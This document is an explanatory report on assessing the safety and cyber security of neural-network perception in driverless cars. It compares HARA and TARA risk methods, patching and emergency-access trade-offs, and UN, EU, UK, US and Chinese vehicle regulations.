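| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Attacks | Someone changes the network's weights |
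| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Machine learning in road vehicles | The training images contain too few capes |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The safety case for the whole automated vehicle | The company argues that the car is safe there despite all of this |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Pavlitska and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of UL 4600, but a third edition followed in March 2023.

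Pavlitska and colleagues also compared how well the standards cover the five kinds of network insufficiency. They found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance on machine learning, including robustness tests and redundancy. Only UL 4600 touches on all five insufficiencies, and it requires the company to justify its safety claims rigorously. They still conclude that the standards do not fully cover the problem.

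ISO 26262, the oldest of the standards, fits neural networks worst. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) held workshops with Swedish automotive experts, who confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of these networks. For example, it calls for coverage testing, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run. In a typical network, processing a single image runs nearly all the code, because every image goes through the same multiplications. Tests could therefore reach almost complete coverage even if no image showed someone in a rain cape. Borg and colleagues recommend surrounding the network with a "safety cage", which is similar to pairing a learned planner with a simple checker.

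### The missed pedestrian as a safety hazard

ISO 26262 introduced hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers take a hazard, here a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, and rate three things:

- Severity (S) runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for injuries that are probably fatal.
- Exposure (E) measures how often the car is in the situation where the hazard matters. It runs from 1 for very rare situations to 4 for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
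- Controllability (C) measures whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. It runs from 1 for easy to 3 for difficult or impossible.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. ISO 26262 lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, a company's normal quality management is enough.

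A driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h could kill her, so S = 3. City driving takes the taxi past crossings all day, so E = 4. Nobody is at the wheel and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear, so C = 3. The total is 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. For a driver-assistance system, engineers might assume that most drivers would brake in time and set C at 2, which lowers the level to ASIL C. The Tempe crash is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

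The result also depends on how engineers describe the situation. If they count only the moments when a pedestrian is in a critical position, say ten seconds in each hour, exposure is 0.3% of driving time. That gives an exposure rating of 2, which lowers the level to ASIL B even though the danger hasn't changed. The standard therefore warns against dividing situations too finely.

HARA assigns each hazard a safety level (ASIL), which determines how much effort engineers must put into preventing it, but it doesn't consider how often the network will miss a pedestrian. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the car meets ten an hour, it will miss one every 100 hours on average, a million times the target rate. Other safeguards would prevent most of those misses from causing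 harm, but a target designed for hardware failures is of little use for errors a network makes on working hardware. Under ISO 21448, engineers instead look for conditions that trigger these errors, such as dark clothing at dusk, and test how the car behaves in them.

### The same miss as a security threat

ISO/SAE 21434 uses threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers first identify an asset, something an attacker could damage. In this example, the asset is the car's list of detected objects, and the property to protect is the list's integrity. The engineers then describe how someone could remove the pedestrian from the list and rate the attack's impact and feasibility. Feasibility depends on how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs.

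Companies can choose how to combine the two ratings. One simple formula is

R = 1 + I × F,

where the impact I is 0 if negligible, 1 if moderate, 1.5 if major and 2 if severe. Feasibility F is 0 if very low, 1 if low, 1.5 if medium and 2 if high. The risk R then runs from 1 to 5. The table applies the formula with illustrative ratings.

| Attack | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip chosen bits in the weights to hide pedestrians | Severe (2) | Very low (0) | 1 |
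| Put up a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian | Severe (2) | Low (1) | 3 |
| Use a published pattern that works on this car | Severe (2) | High (2) | 5 |
| Put a picture of a car in the road to make the taxi brake | Major (1.5) | High (2) | 4 |

The second attack gets a low feasibility rating partly because only 2 of 30 published sign attacks worked in tests on commercial cars. The last attack needs little more than a cardboard box, which triggered an emergency stop in a German car park test.

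These hazards rank differently in HARA. Needless braking in traffic might have a severity of 2, an exposure of 4 and a controllability of 2, because the driver behind can often brake too. These add up to 8, which is ASIL B, well below the missed pedestrian's D. In the TARA, the picture in the road scores 4 and the unpublished pattern only 3. A company might therefore neglect needless braking if it relied on HARA alone, or put too little effort into hidden pedestrians if it relied on this TARA alone.

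HARA and TARA give different results because they measure likelihood differently. HARA uses exposure, which is how often ordinary driving brings the car into a dangerous situation, but an attacker can wait for that situation or create it. TARA uses feasibility, which is how hard the attack is and has no equivalent in HARA. A TARA rating can also change quickly. If someone publishes a working pattern, the risk rises from 3 to 5 while the HARA level stays at D.

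Neither the severity scale nor the impact scale distinguishes well between a danger to one car and a danger to a fleet. A fatal injury already receives the highest rating on both, so a forged update that endangers 3,000 cars can get the same ratings as a poster that endangers one. Engineers have to consider the size of the fleet separately.

### A joint assessment

Pavlitska and colleagues combine HARA and TARA in one workflow for camera perception at Level 3 and above. Both analyses start from the same description of the system, a network that receives camera images and sends a list of objects to the planner. Engineers then work out how each insufficiency could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it. They rate the hazards and threats separately, but compare the results before choosing safety goals and protections.

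| Insufficiency | Safety hazard | Example of a threat | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in its path | High |
| Robustness | A crafted input leads to a crash or a missed object | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow down perception | Medium |
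| Explainability | Engineers overlook ways the network can fail | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
| Plausibility | A phantom obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Someone inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |

Safety and security are most closely linked through robustness, since the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidental errors and makes attacks possible. Plausibility arguably matters less for safety than for security, because implausible objects can mislead the car without triggering its usual safeguards.

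Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment. They did not use incident data or ask a wider group of experts to check them. Some ratings are debatable. In the HARA, they treat late perception as a failure to brake that no driver could correct in time, but in the TARA they give it only a medium impact. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay can mean hitting a pedestrian at 35 km/h, so a high rating seems more appropriate. They also rate data poisoning as highly feasible because injecting images is easy. That may be true for a developer that trains on public images, but it is less convincing for one that uses only recordings from its own cars.

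The workflow also leaves out three assets that the five insufficiencies do not directly affect: the computer's runtime environment, its configuration and calibration data, and the system for training and updating models. It therefore largely excludes attacks that flip bits in memory or forge an update, which could do far more damage than a sticker. A company would still need an ordinary TARA for these assets.

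The main benefit is probably that safety and security engineers have to discuss the same system. The ratings are less reliable. With the formula above, raising the feasibility rating of a severe attack from low to medium raises the risk from 3 to 4, which could decide whether a company acts on it.

### When one protection weakens another

Stopping protects people from many errors, but it also gives an attacker a way to block traffic. Suppose a car stops whenever its camera or its lidar detects a person. An attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide a pedestrian, but only one to halt the car. If the car stops only when both sensors detect a person, the reverse is true. No simple voting rule for two sensors makes both attacks difficult.

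A graded response reduces the problem. The car can slow down when one sensor detects a person, then stop if the other confirms the detection or if the gap becomes too short to wait for confirmation. An attacker who fools one sensor at a distance can then slow traffic but cannot easily stop it.

A forged order to stop the whole fleet would be much worse than a fake pedestrian. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle regulators' papers, lists an October 2026 British paper on remote support. The paper separates remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone lifts the order, from remote assistance. It also raises the possibility of rules for cars that do not receive expected remote support. A company could require two employees to approve any order to stop the fleet, and the cars could pull over gradually instead of braking where they are. Both measures would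 also slow a genuine emergency stop.

The need to patch software quickly can conflict with the time needed to gather evidence that the patched vehicle is safe. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cyber security, requires manufacturers to deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe". They must also notify the approval authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cyber security performance, and the authority can demand further assessment. Attackers may exploit a known vulnerability within days, while evidence about rare crashes takes far longer to collect. Driving 275 million miles without a death could show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, but at 5 million miles a week this would take 55 weeks.

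Companies can instead release a patch to a few cars first. Suppose a patch introduces an error that one car would encounter once in 100 days of driving. Thirty cars would have a 26% chance of revealing it in one day and an 88% chance in a week. But the rest of the fleet would still have the security hole during that week. The company could reduce the danger by switching off the vulnerable connection until the patch is ready. It could also design the software so that patching the gateway leaves the driving network unchanged, which would greatly reduce the testing needed.

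If the patch causes bad driving, the company will want to restore the old software, but a secure car won't install old versions. The company can instead combine the old driving software with the security fix and sign the result as a new version. Building and testing that version takes time, so the company needs to prepare in advance.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that regulators oversee how a company manages its AI, including its data, training, testing and changes to models. Authorities would then not need to approve every model update again. This could speed up security fixes, but it would rely heavily on the company's own testing, which is risky. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

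Access control can hinder rescuers. Firefighters may need to move a driverless taxi or make sure it won't drive off while they free someone from underneath. A secret code could give them control of the car, but it would keep others out only until it leaked. If 1,000 fire stations had the same code and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%.

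Limiting what the emergency control can do makes it safer. A switch that only stops the automated driving system and releases the parking brake does not let anyone steer the car remotely or install software. Someone could misuse the switch to strand the taxi, but people can already do that by standing in front of the car. The switch should also work without a network connection or a call to the company, because one caller waited a long time on Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco blackout. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) already includes a test in which someone outside the vehicle overrides or deactivates the system. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on emergency responders in its new voluntary guidance.

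### The UN rules

UN vehicle regulations made under a 1958 agreement bind the countries that apply them, including EU members, Japan and the UK. An authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and other participating countries recognise the approval.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have a cyber security management system, which an authority certifies for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protections. The authority then runs or joins tests on a sample of these protections. The manufacturer's duties continue until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, and it must report on attacks and the state of its protections at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's reports or responses are inadequate.

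The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern servers, messages, updates and stored data. The list has no obvious entry for printed patterns or poisoned training clips, although manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". How well the regulation covers attacks on neural networks therefore depends a good deal on the manufacturer and the authority.

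The security company VicOne states in *UN R155 compliance* that Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval body, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval. A carmaker that buys its perception network must therefore identify the supplier's risks and pass on its security requirements.

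Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires a certificate for the manufacturer's update management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a proposal from May that would require the same authority to issue these certificates and approve the vehicle. A manufacturer could no longer get the certificate in one country and the vehicle approval in another.

The rules for automated driving systems are newer. On 24 June 2026, UN regulators adopted a binding regulation, number 185, and a similar technical regulation that countries can use as a template. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth do so, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that both regulations would take effect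 in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

Regulation 185 covers Level 3 and above. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, a device that records safety-related data, and continuous monitoring of cars in use. They must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the template does not set a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that both sets of rules depend more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

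This approach has an advantage for neural networks, because a company could train its network to pass a fixed set of test scenarios without teaching it much about other streets. However, most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, and two authorities may judge the same argument differently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology."

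The new rules also connect safety reporting with security. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would report any cyber security threat they identify against a safety-relevant control unit. The earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. Regulators are still discussing end-to-end networks. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether these networks need special requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a network's decisions or find the cause of an accident.

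### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has been able to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. In March 2026 it lifted that limit for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. In January, the European Commission (2026) had called the limit the biggest remaining barrier for other uses and said it was working to remove it. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the new UN regulation to its approval system.

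EU approval can depend heavily on one country's judgment. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected that an EU committee might allow hands-off driving in cities based on a single national approval. The objection concerned Tesla's driver assistance, but the same problem could arise with driverless cars if a manufacturer chose the most lenient authority.

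Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step to vehicle approval. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a vehicle must first meet technical standards, and a separate authorisation process then examines whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. Regulation continues while the vehicle is in use.

Much of this is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for automated passenger services became available in May 2026, when the government also opened applications for pilots. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" to market unauthorised vehicles to the public. The government consulted until 9 September on ten draft safety principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles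 for automated vehicles*. The government plans to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

The draft principles do not settle how Britain will assess safety and security together. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves questions about cyber security to separate work on the wider framework. Separating the two makes the rules easier to draft, but someone will still have to decide whether a security fix can be released before the safety tests are complete.

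### China and the United States

China and the United States do not take part in the 1958 agreement and are not bound by Regulation 185. Both belong to the group of countries that developed the parallel template, which takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules. Inside Global Tech notes that China may adopt it. China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024) and software updates (GB 44496-2024) have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

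In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically covered automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance and plans to accept them for a year. States can impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

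Federal standards are still written for cars with some parts that a driverless car may not need, such as a steering wheel or mirrors. A company that leaves them out can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The law that created these exemptions generally limited them to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. A driverless taxi with ordinary controls doesn't need an exemption, so its neural network doesn't need federal approval before the taxi carries passengers.

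The United States does restrict some software before sale. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bans automated driving software and certain connection software from suppliers tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to related connection hardware in model year 2030. A supplier's origin is a crude measure of security, since the flaws in the Jeep were in an American car. The rule makes more sense for backdoors, because origin may be one of the few warning signs a regulator has.

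### Approve first or correct later?

The argument for approval before sale is that an independent authority can find a weakness before it endangers anyone. Without waiting for a rare event on the road, an examiner can test whether the brakes accept forged messages, whether the car rejects unsigned software and whether it stops safely after losing a sensor. The company also has a reason to fix problems early, because changes are cheaper then and it cannot sell the car without approval.

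Approval is much worse at finding rare perception errors. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles, a 10,000-mile test has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 600,000 miles daily, so the mistake would typically appear within two days. The company can then correct every car with an update. If each update needed a new approval, cars would drive with known errors for longer.

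Correcting errors afterwards, however, exposes other road users to those errors. It also works only if someone notices the error and the correction fixes it, and the school-bus violations continued after Waymo's update. Regulators can reduce the harm by acting on near misses instead of waiting for crashes. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission paper that tested such warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. This is promising, but a measure with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

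Security risks weaken the case for waiting until cars are on the road to find and fix problems. Accidental errors usually appear in one car at a time, which gives the company a chance to respond. An attacker who controls the update system could affect the whole fleet before the first incident report arrives. It therefore makes sense for an authority to check update keys, access to the brakes and emergency stops before sale, even if it leaves more of the network's driving performance to be monitored and corrected later.
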